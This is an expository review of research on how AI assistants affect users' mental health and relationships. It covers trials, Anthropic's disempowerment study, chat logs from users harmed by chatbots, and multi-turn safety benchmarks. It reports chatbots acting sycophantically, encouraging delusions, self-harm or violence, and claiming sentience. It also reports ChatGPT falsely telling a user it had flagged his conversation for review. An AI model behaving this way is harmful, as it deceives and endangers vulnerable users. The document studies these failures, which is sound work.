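Opinions about Replika varied a good deal. The more humanlike people considered it, the more they thought it had improved their relationships with family and friends, with a correlation of 0.71 by the last day. Yet people who saw it as more humanlike didn't have better or worse scores for social health. As with most patients who received a debriefing, the benefit they perceived didn't match the measured result, though in this case there was no measurable harm.

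The trial was too small to rule out modest harm. Only 155 people finished, which gave it about a one in four chance of detecting an effect as large as the difference in social satisfaction that Ibrahim's team found.

Trials of chatbots for mental health are more encouraging. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomised 147 people to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no help. Those in the ChatGPT group talked to it three times a week about whatever was bothering them, much as Dana did. After three weeks, depression scores had improved more in both chatbot groups than in the group without help, by 0.47 standard deviations for the therapy chatbot and 0.44 for ChatGPT.

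This is direct evidence that talking to a general assistant about one's problems can help, at least for a few weeks, but the evidence is weak. Neither chatbot showed a significant benefit on a second depression questionnaire or on the measures of anxiety and wellbeing. Participants knew which group they were in, so those given a chatbot may have expected to feel better. Only 39 percent of those given the therapy chatbot completed all nine sessions. The trial also excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment.

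Other trials found similar results. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies and finds that depression consistently fell in the short term, but results for anxiety were mixed. In one of the first trials, students who used the chatbot Woebot for two weeks improved by about 0.44 standard deviations more on depression than students who only received information. *The Digital Mirror* cites a month-long trial of 210 patients by Heinz and colleagues as evidence that newer chatbots based on language models can also reduce symptoms in the short term.

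*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app, at several institutions. Loneliness fell over the semester even among people without the app, though it fell faster among those with it. Fang's team couldn't rule out this kind of background change. People with Flourish also gained in positive mood and resilience.

Designers usually build therapy chatbots around exercises and goals. The one in Kuta's trial, for example, asked people to identify a problem and then find a small step towards solving it. Success with such a product is weak evidence about an assistant that lets someone go over the same quarrel for two months. But ChatGPT did about as well as the therapy chatbot in that trial, so a fixed structure may matter less than the designers hoped, at least over three weeks.

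Many trials of therapy chatbots are also short. *Safety and User Experience* compared a version of Woebot that used generative AI with an older version that followed fixed rules. The trial randomised 160 people and lasted two weeks, with no follow-up. A trial like this can show whether the new version is worse than the old one, but it can't detect harm that both versions cause or harm that takes more than two weeks to appear.

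### How far the results apply to someone like Dana

Dana used her assistant much more than the participants in these trials did. She had about nine hundred turns over sixty nights, while participants who completed all their sessions in the three-week sycophancy trial had between 84 and 240. Fang's participants spent about two and a half hours with ChatGPT over a month, and Luettgau's spent twenty minutes. If the effects build up steadily, they could be several times larger in someone like Dana. They could also level off, as people's enthusiasm for the warmer models did.

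*Living with AI Companions* (2026), which was not a randomised trial, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower wellbeing, which the researchers link to less contact with people. But participants chose whether to keep using chatbots, and those whose friendships were failing had more reason to, so the chatbots may not have caused the lower wellbeing. The researchers adjusted statistically for the 63 percent who didn't return, which helps only as far as they could predict who would leave.

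The randomised trials also removed some of the conditions that might make an assistant harmful. Several teams recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants talked at set times, often about set topics, and had the same number of sessions whether they were getting better or worse. In a trial with four sessions a week, someone who feels worse can't respond by talking to the assistant more and end up feeling worse still. But using topics chosen to make agreement harmful probably made sycophancy look more harmful than it is in ordinary use, where much of the agreement is deserved.

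The choice of models also limits these findings. The teams of Ibrahim, Luettgau, Fang and Kuta all used versions of GPT-4o, and Kirk's team used an open model much smaller than the best ones available. Companies have since changed how their assistants behave, so these effects may be larger or smaller in newer products, although people's liking for agreement probably hasn't changed much.

As in Bergin's psychotherapy studies, a small average effect could hide serious harm to a few people. The difference of 0.19 points in social satisfaction could mean that nearly everyone was 0.19 points less satisfied, which few people would notice, or that one person in ten lost 1.9 points on a seven-point scale and the rest weren't affected.

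Researchers could partly distinguish these possibilities from the spread of scores. The published effect size implies a standard deviation of about 0.95 for social satisfaction. If the assistant had lowered scores by 1.9 points in a random tenth of the group, the whole group's standard deviation would have risen to about 1.1, which should be detectable with several hundred people in each group. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether sycophancy had stronger effects on people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice, and found no sign of this in their main outcomes. But social satisfaction wasn't one of those outcomes, and the people most at risk may share some other characteristic.

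Most of these trials also compared one use of an assistant with another, so they couldn't detect an effect common to both. Some trials compared users' loneliness, wellbeing or symptoms with those of people who had no chatbot. Of these, the Replika and ChatGPT trials found no harm on average, but both were small.

The two trials of sycophancy come closest to the case of someone who rates every reply well and gets worse. In both, the assistant that people rated more highly had the worse effect. But like the results of McCord's survey of the Cambridge-Somerville men, these are results for groups, and the people who gave the highest ratings may not be the people who were affected. To find out, researchers would have to compare the later satisfaction of the people who rated their sessions most highly with that of similar people who used the neutral assistant.

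## What real conversations and their ratings show

In the trials, researchers chose what people talked about and how often. Records of ordinary use show what people do when they make those choices themselves. Some records include the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but almost none show how the user was doing a month later.

### Three forms of disempowerment potential

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The researchers, from Anthropic and outside institutions, call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

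A transcript seldom shows whether any of these outcomes occurred. Someone reading Dana's conversations couldn't check whether her partner had been unfair, or what she really wanted from the relationship. The researchers therefore measured disempowerment potential, or whether a conversation is the kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands the illness. Whether that disempowers the patient depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's interests.

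The table gives approximate rates from the paper and from Anthropic's summary of it.

| Form | What could happen | Moderate cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant gives the user false beliefs or confirms them | 1 in 245 conversations | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user leaves moral judgments to the assistant | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves personal decisions and actions to the assistant | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

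Even the most common severe form appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Going along with a questionable belief counts as moderate reality distortion, while agreeing that there is a government plot counts as severe. Severe action distortion may be the rarest partly because its definition requires the user to hand over many decisions in different parts of life, and a single conversation rarely covers that much.

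The risk of false beliefs came mostly from Claude agreeing with what users already thought, and seldom from Claude making things up. These beliefs were most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling, which Dana's assistant guessed at every night. In one group of severe cases, which ran from 15 to more than 200 exchanges, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "manipulative" and told users to leave. The users kept asking for Claude's judgment and accepted it. Some of those partners were presumably abusive, but Claude had heard only the users' side.

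### From conversations to people

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations where the question hardly arises, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". It also summarised common patterns so the researchers could study them without reading individual users' conversations.

On a test set, more than 95 percent of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is an easy standard on a four-level scale, since a model that always answered "mild" would fail it only on the severe cases. As with the alerts to therapists, false alarms can also outnumber true cases. If Opus wrongly labelled one conversation in 2,000 as severe reality distortion, about two-thirds of the conversations it labelled severe would be mistakes. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

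The rates also varied widely by subject. Software development came up in about 40 percent of conversations and rarely raised any concern. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one form.

A rate per conversation doesn't show how many people are affected, either. Suppose every user had sixty conversations, as Dana did, and 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for reality distortion. The share of users affected could be anywhere from 1 in 1,300, if all of those users' conversations were like this, to about 1 in 22, if no user had more than one.

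### Which conversations users liked

Sharma and colleagues studied ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025, all rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down by users. They compared the share of thumbs-ups in different groups of interactions with the average for the whole sample. They also looked for signs that the potential for harm had become real, which they call actualised disempowerment.

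| What the classifier found | Share of thumbs-ups |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential, in any of the three forms | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Above average |
| Signs that the user had acted, or judged someone, against their own values | Well below average |

The first result held across all subject areas, so it doesn't arise just because people rate personal conversations more kindly than faulty code.

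The difference between the last two rows suggests which harms a rating can detect. A user who sends a message that Claude drafted, and then sees it damage a relationship, knows that something has gone wrong. Some of these users returned to the conversation and wrote things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". But a user who has come to believe that his colleagues are spying on him will judge the next reply by that belief, so a reply that agrees with him looks accurate. A company that trained on thumbs ratings could therefore be rewarding the replies that caused this second kind of harm.

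Part of the contrast, however, comes from how the classifier recognised these cases. Typical signs of an adopted belief included remarks like "you've opened my eyes", while those of a regretted action included "you made me do stupid things". Users who have just thanked the assistant for opening their eyes are more likely to press thumbs-up. The result therefore applies to harms that users commented on, which may not be typical. A user who sent a disastrous message and never came back to complain would count only as a case of potential harm, perhaps with a thumbs-up from before she sent it.

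Events sometimes contradict false beliefs. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer who went to the beach one evening in April 2025 for a date with someone who never came. Small's belief had led to a prediction she could check, but Dana might never be able to test her beliefs about what her partner secretly feels.

### What the thumbs ratings leave open

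Users chose whether to rate their conversations, so those who did may differ from those who didn't. Anthropic points out that people tend to rate conversations that stand out, and that pressing either rating button sends the company the full text. Suppose 80 percent of users liked their conversation, whether or not it had disempowerment potential. If dissatisfied users with an embarrassing personal conversation were half as likely as everyone else to rate it, those conversations would appear to have 89 percent approval instead of 80.

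The researchers also had no alternative replies to compare. A user who liked hearing that her partner was in the wrong might have liked a more careful answer just as much. And the researchers treated each rating as applying to the whole conversation, so the sample can't show whether someone like Dana would approve of every reply.

The researchers also examined each conversation separately. If Dana had been using Claude that December, about eight of her sixty conversations would have fallen within the study period, and the researchers could not have known that those conversations came from the same person.

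In the rated sample, moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but the increase continued gradually for months, so the new models can't fully explain it. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Or people may have had fewer plain mistakes to complain about as models improved, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the ratings. Anthropic reports that sycophancy declined with each generation of its models. If so, something other than sycophancy must have caused the rise, such as a change in what people asked for or who chose to rate.

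### What a preference model rewarded

If users like disempowering conversations, a preference model trained on human judgments might reward them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

The team first had Opus write 3,600 invented conversations, each ending with a message that invited a disempowering reply, such as a request to be told what to do. Haiku, instructed to behave badly, answered each one ten times. The team kept the 360 conversations that had most often produced disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus judged which were disempowering. A reply could count as disempowering if it answered a moral question outright for the user instead of helping them work out their own view.

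The preference model picked the reply it scored highest from a random batch. With a batch of one, the share of disempowering picks is the share that Sonnet wrote. As the batch grows towards 32, the preference model's scores have more effect on which replies are picked. The disempowering share would rise if the model tended to score those replies above the others, and fall if it tended to score them below.

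The share hardly moved in either direction, even though there were other replies to choose from. If nine in ten replies to a message were disempowering, a batch of 32 would still have a 97 percent chance of containing at least one that was not. To show what a strong preference would look like, the team also simulated a preference model that always avoided disempowering replies when it could.

The preference model didn't reproduce the users' apparent preference, which is more encouraging than the thumbs ratings alone, but it didn't counteract the problem either. If an assistant already tends to tell people what to do, training it with such a preference model would leave that habit roughly unchanged unless some other reward discouraged it.

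The test could have missed a weak preference. Suppose half the replies were disempowering and the preference model scored them a tenth of a standard deviation higher on average. Picking the best of 32 would raise their share only from 50 to about 55 percent, but reinforcement learning can optimize for the model's scores much more strongly. Opus sometimes classified replies inconsistently for no apparent reason, and such random errors would make a real preference harder to detect. The conversations were also deliberately extreme, so the preference model might behave differently on ordinary ones.

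### Nineteen people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 users who had suffered psychologically from using chatbots, by their own or their families' account. Several joined the study through a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages, an average of about 20,600 per person, which is eleven times as many as Dana and her assistant exchanged. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

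The team drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a delusional belief or a claim by the chatbot to be conscious. A Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, applied them to every message. On a sample of 560 judgments, it agreed with the majority of human raters 78 percent of the time. Agreement was much worse for some codes, and barely better than chance for whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

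According to Gemini's coding, 15.5 percent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and 21 percent of the chatbots' messages implied that the chatbot was sentient. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5 percent of their messages. One chatbot described a user's idea as the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages counted as sycophantic in some way, but the category includes summarising what the user has just written, which a good listener also does. The team had no logs from similar heavy users who stayed well, so nobody can tell from these figures whether sycophancy was more common in the harmful conversations than in ordinary ones.

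After a user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as they did after other messages. When a user expressed such interest, the chatbot became much more likely to do the same within the next three messages. Affection may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to become affectionate.

One of the 19 people whose logs were studied died by suicide. Moore and colleagues checked by hand the 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Chatbots acknowledged the person's pain in about two-thirds of these cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56 percent. In about one case in ten, they encouraged or assisted self-harm. When users wrote about violence towards others, the chatbots encouraged it in a third of cases according to the paper's main account, though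 one passage gives 17 percent.

One participant, after realising the chatbot might have lied, told it that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". The study contains no thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but the remark suggests some people would still view a chatbot favourably even after recognising the harm.

### Allan Brooks's transcripts

In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Steven Adler (2025), a former OpenAI researcher, analysed one such case from start to finish, with the user's permission, using more than a million words of transcripts. For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged the user, Allan Brooks, to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. It urged him to warn government agencies.

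When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT told him it had marked the conversation for human review as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't do this. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team himself, describing a severe psychological impact. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. After he protested, another reply suggested that he give a thumbs-down to any response that was wrong or problematic.

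The thumbs-down button is a poor remedy for this kind of harm. While Brooks believed ChatGPT, he had little reason to press it, and afterwards he would have had to work out which replies to rate down in a million words of text.

Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. It is unclear whether OpenAI was using such tools on its conversations at the time, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the company's investigators were then looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

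OpenAI has since had AI judges review millions of real conversations for faults in its models' behaviour. Users seemed unable to notice some of the faults the judges found. A judge like this could have caught the Brooks case early, but it would help less with Dana, whose assistant might never write anything that looks wrong.

Users can also tell a chatbot things that nobody close to them knows. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29, had told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and at first they put it down to her job search. Patients in the Norwegian interviews hid their decline in much the same way. We can't tell from Rottenberg's story whether she would have confided in a person if ChatGPT hadn't been there.

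### Company figures on crises and attachment

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the most detailed company figures. Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, so even small percentages represent a lot of people.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a given week | Out of 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
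| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up. OpenAI warns that the estimates include some false alarms and may change significantly as its methods improve.

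OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by 65 to 80 percent. Clinicians agreed with each other on which replies were unsatisfactory 71 to 77 percent of the time. The estimate covers only the replies, and OpenAI published no measurements of how the users fared afterwards.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry safety information from one conversation to later ones, because a request can look harmless until it is read alongside earlier ones. In simulations of suicide and self-harm risk across several conversations, the update improved the rate of safe replies by 39 percent. The notes cover only acute danger, so two months of worsening sleep and unsent messages wouldn't trigger one. OpenAI gives no new figures for how common these crises are.

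*ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report which found that another safeguard, a system meant to warn parents, hadn't done so.

*How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5 percent of conversations with Claude. In the later study by Sharma and colleagues, about 1 conversation in 1,200 showed severe attachment to Claude and 1 in 2,500 showed severe dependence on it. About 1 in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, though people can be vulnerable for reasons unrelated to Claude.

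### Why these figures don't give a deterioration rate

These percentages can't be compared directly with the 5 to 10 percent of therapy clients who are usually said to get worse, because the figures measure different things. They therefore don't show that assistants are much safer than therapy.

| Figure | What researchers counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | Conversations with severe potential for reality distortion | Claude conversations in one week |
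| 0.15% | Users with signs of suicidal planning or intent | People using ChatGPT in a given week |
| 15.5% | Messages showing delusional thinking | Messages from 19 users who reported harm |
| 5–10% | Clients whose measured state got worse | Clients in therapy |

Only the last row is about change over time. None of the studies of conversations measured how people were doing at the start, and a user who shows signs of mania in the first message may already have been ill for weeks.

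The researchers didn't measure the same people again later, either. Anthropic found that people who came to Claude for advice or support tended to express more positive feelings as a conversation went on. This is the closest these records come to a before-and-after measurement, but it covers only a single conversation.

Weekly figures don't show how many users are affected over a year. If 0.15 percent of users show signs of strong attachment each week, they could be the same people all year or different people every week. If they were different people, 7.8 percent of users would show such signs at some point in the year, assuming the same people used ChatGPT throughout. Neither percentage would show how many of them had got worse.

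A company would also need a comparison group, for the same reason that therapy trials do. Without one, an improvement could look like harm. If an assistant became better at helping people in crisis, more of them might come to it and write openly about how they felt, and the company would count more crises.

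## Testing whole conversations with simulated users

Conversation logs can reveal faults only after people have started using an assistant. To find faults before release, testers send the assistant prepared messages and grade its replies. Most of these tests grade a single reply or the last reply of a short scripted exchange.

In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Hamilton Morrin of King's College London and four colleagues argue that testers should grade whole conversations. They compare current practice to an alcohol programme that helps only people who are already visibly jaundiced. In the cases that worry clinicians, a user's convictions harden over days or weeks, often across hundreds of exchanges. The researchers want tests to record when the first worrying reply appears, how the problem builds and whether the assistant recovers. Medical examiners already assess trainee doctors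 in a similar way, by watching them interview an actor from start to finish.

Long conversations should also be tested because assistants can behave worse as a conversation goes on. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. In 2023 Microsoft temporarily limited the length of sessions with its Bing chatbot because longer ones were more likely to stray from the intended tone.

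Morrin and colleagues add that no transcript reliably reveals a person's mental state. A calm user and an agitated one can type much the same words. Some of the psychiatric patients at highest risk say the least, while others whose thoughts seem completely disordered are no danger to anyone. The researchers would therefore also ask people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would still consider contrary evidence and how strongly they want to continue, and later find out how they slept. This follow-up requires real people, so it can't be done when a language model plays the user.

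### How a simulated conversation works

The tester gives the simulated user a vulnerability, such as a fear of being abandoned, and an aim, such as getting reassurance to avoid something difficult. The simulated user writes a message, the assistant replies, and the two continue up to a fixed number of turns. A model judge then scores each reply against a rubric, and the tester plots the scores by turn.

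The resulting curve shows how the assistant's behavior changes over the conversation, which an average doesn't. For example, if higher scores are worse, an assistant that scores 6, 5, 3 and 2 over four turns and one that scores 2, 3, 5 and 6 both average 4, but the first is recovering from a bad start and the second is getting worse.

In an invented five-turn test, the simulated user has the same failing relationship as Dana, fears being left and wants to put off the talk with her partner. She first asks for help preparing for the talk on Saturday. In each later message she mentions another worry, and the assistant responds sensibly.

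| Turn | What the reply supports | Grade by itself | When the talk will happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafting an opening sentence | Pass | Saturday |
| 2 | Waiting until she has slept properly | Pass | Sunday |
| 3 | Waiting until her partner is in a better mood | Pass | Next week |
| 4 | Not explaining everything to her sister tonight | Pass | Next week |
| 5 | Waiting until her partner's busy month at work is over | Pass | Next month |

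Each of these replies is reasonable on its own. Exhausted people should probably put off serious talks, and the user doesn't have to explain herself to her sister every night. But over the conversation she has postponed the talk from Saturday to next month, and her sister, who might have asked how it went, doesn't know about it. A better assistant could have pointed out at turn 5 that this was the third postponement and asked what she was afraid would happen.

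A judge that scores each message and reply separately would pass all five exchanges, and the scores would show no change over the conversation. The judge could notice the delays if it read the whole conversation and its rubric covered avoidance or whether the user is any closer to what she came for.

### Five sets of tests

Researchers have built several such tests, which differ in who writes the user's messages. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) introduced psychosis-bench, a set of fixed scripts about delusions. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) uses scenarios generated from 18 reported cases of serious harm involving chatbots.

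In the other three tests, the simulated user responds to what the assistant writes. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIM-VAIL, which covers a range of psychiatric vulnerabilities. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) describes a program that searches for conversations that go wrong. VERA-MH, from a team at the mental health company Spring Health, covers only suicide risk. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe its current version in *VERA-MH*.

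| Test | Simulated users | Turns | Assistants | What the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| psychosis-bench, Au Yeung and colleagues | 16 scripts | 12 | 8 | The conversation so far |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | 2,160 scenarios | About 18 | 4 | One message and reply, with a description of the scenario |
| SIM-VAIL, Weilnhammer and colleagues | 30 profiles | Up to 10 | 9 | One message and reply for the curve; everything for the overall score |
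| TherapyProbe, Chandra and colleagues | 12 personas, 6 of them in the main test | 12–15 in its main example | 3 | The conversation |
| VERA-MH, Belli and colleagues | 100 personas | Up to 30 | 4 | The whole conversation |

The user in psychosis-bench starts out lonely, curious or anxious, develops a delusion and finally plans something dangerous. Joshua Au Yeung, a clinician and one of Morrin's co-authors, wrote two versions of each story, one in which the user is open about the delusion and the plan and one in which the user only hints at them. The judge gives a reply 0 if it challenges the delusion, 2 if it endorses it and 1 if it does neither. Across eight models the mean was 0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.88. Because only three scores are possible, these figures imply that the models challenged the delusion in about 44 percent of replies and endorsed it in about 35 percent.

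Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with a mean of 0.26, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, with 1.34. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested that the user seek help. On average, models suggested it in 1.6 of the last six turns when users only hinted, compared with 2.9 when users were open.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues used GPT-5 to vary the age, sex, income and circumstances of the people in their 18 cases, which involved addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They then ran all 2,160 scenarios with four models. The judge, GPT-5-mini, rated 37 percent of the replies it classified as making further harm more likely and 53 percent as making it less likely. Although the conversations were long, the researchers withheld the earlier turns from the judge, so it rated each reply on its own and would pass a sequence like the one in the invented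 example.

In both tests, the user's messages follow a planned decline, so the user gets worse however the assistant replies. The results show how assistants respond to a user who is getting worse, but they can't show whether an assistant caused the decline.

SIM-VAIL's simulated users each combine one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment) with one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting help with a risky plan. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran each combination three times with each of nine assistants, for a total of 810 conversations. Concerning behaviour, scored from 1 to 10, rose as conversations went on, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the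 same company, except for Grok.

The researchers also tested whether one bad reply leads to others. They took conversations in which a reply had scored at least 7, replaced that reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the assistant's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than when the same conversation continued from the original reply. The improvement was small but showed no clear sign of fading.

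The judge that produced SIM-VAIL's curve was given only one exchange at a time, so a rising curve means that the replies themselves got worse, not that acceptable replies added up to harm. The overall scores could in principle detect that second problem, because they came from a judge that was given the whole conversation.

Scores were lowest for simulated users with OCD and for those who wanted reassurance. This may be because assistants handle these users well, or because ten turns are too few for the relief to wear off and for users to feel the urge to ask again.

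Chandra and colleagues tested three small, openly available mental health chatbots. When asked directly about suicide in a message, the chatbots had given suitable crisis resources in 85 to 92 percent of cases. In longer conversations, the researchers' program found 67 distinct ways for them to fail. Nineteen of these were "validation spirals", the most common type, in which the chatbot repeatedly sympathises with a user's hopelessness without offering another view or a way of coping. The program focused on whatever led to failure, so 67 is not a failure rate.

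Their main example is less convincing than it seems, because single-reply grading with a good rubric could have caught the problem. They describe each reply as seemingly appropriate, but by the fifth turn the user has written that everyone would be better off without them, and the chatbot only sympathises. A clinician reading that one exchange would probably object that the chatbot should have asked about suicide.

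VERA-MH produces a grid of 20 numbers for each assistant, so it doesn't give a simple ranking. Belli and colleagues ran the current version on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues had clinicians check an earlier version, using 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The clinicians gave the worst grade, "high potential for harm", in 24 percent of their ratings. According to the model judge, the assistants failed in half of the conversations to establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe.

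### Whether judges agree with clinicians

An early VERA-MH judge was far too lenient. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that 88 percent of the judge's ratings were "best practice", compared with 46 percent of the clinicians' ratings. The team later replaced the general rubric with a series of narrow questions, most of them yes-or-no, and trained the clinicians who would check the judge.

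Bentley and colleagues then measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the judge and the clinicians' majority view. Three other models performed about as well when used as judges. But depending on the model, the judges missed between 15 and 23 percent of the cases the clinicians considered potentially very harmful.

Agreement was much weaker in SIM-VAIL, where 27 doctors rated how concerning single exchanges were. Their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the judge's and at 0.41 with one another's. Weilnhammer and colleagues correctly conclude that the judge was at least as reliable as another clinician, but the 0.41 also shows how little the doctors agreed. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. One of the researchers, a psychiatrist, agreed with the judge more closely on whole conversations,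 at 0.73, but he had helped to design the test.

The two studies used different statistics, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, people probably agree more easily on whether an assistant gave a crisis number than on whether a reply is broadly concerning. Judging Dana's conversations would be more like the second task.

A judge that agreed perfectly with clinicians would only be as good as a clinician reading a transcript. The therapists who were compared with Lambert's algorithm missed nearly every deterioration, even though they had met their clients.

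### Tests by AI companies

In October 2025, OpenAI published a test with conversations of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm. According to Morrin and colleagues, the August version of GPT-5 gave desirable replies less often as conversations got longer, while the October version was more stable. They want companies to report this kind of curve, which shows how performance changes with conversation length.

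OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says more than 170 mental health experts helped with the October update. OpenAI also added tests for emotional reliance and mental health, in which AI models check whether replies break the company's rules. More recently, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in serious situations where the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings, and the same is true of conversation tests.

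Anthropic's test results suggest that a model's responses to single messages can be a poor guide to how it handles longer conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 percent of single messages that clearly involved a risk of suicide or self-harm. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of 64 percent for the later Opus 4.6 in multi-turn conversations on the same subject. The tests differed in more than length, so length can't account for the whole gap. Mythos Preview scored 94 percent, but the summary attributes the improvement to updated graders, so part of it may reflect the change in grading rather than better responses.

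Progress since then has been uneven. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It largely fixed this in its own app, claude.ai, by changing the app's standing instructions. Other companies that build products on the same models write their own instructions, so their users may not benefit. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 over many turns, though its replies were sometimes too long and detailed, and that Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests.

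The results for Google's models come from outside teams. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored poorly on psychosis-bench. In the VERA-MH study, agreement between the judge and clinicians was lower for conversations with Gemini 3 (0.71) than for those with GPT-4o (0.92).

These company tests mostly concern dangers that a reader can recognise in the text. The mental health section of one Anthropic system card, for example, covers suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. An assistant could do well on all of these tests and still help Dana postpone the talk every night.

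### Simulated users can't get worse

Simulated users don't actually lose sleep or contact with family, so researchers can give them numbers that represent their state, as Steenstra and colleagues did with their simulated patients. After each message from the AI therapist, the patient model updates its ratings for ten qualities, such as hopelessness and craving, on a scale from 1 to 5. Between sessions, it generates the events of the patient's week, including any relapse. In EmoAgent, a project Chandra and colleagues describe, 34 percent of simulations ended with worse scores on a standard depression questionnaire.

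But those scores are a model's guesses about how a person would react. In TherapyProbe, sympathetic replies reduce the simulated user's distress and increase its trust. That rule is reasonable for a single session, and it would make a simulated Dana feel better after each one. It wouldn't reproduce the slow rise in her distress unless the researchers had built that rise into the simulation.

Clinical training has a similar problem. Trainees practise with actors who play patients, but according to Steenstra and colleagues, no study has shown that assessments with actors can detect or predict harm from treatment or deterioration in real patients. There is little evidence that trainees who do well in role-play get better results with clients, and the findings are mixed. Steenstra and colleagues see this as a reason to give simulated patients an inner state, which an actor's performance lacks.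 But a simulated inner state hasn't yet been shown to predict what happens to real people either.

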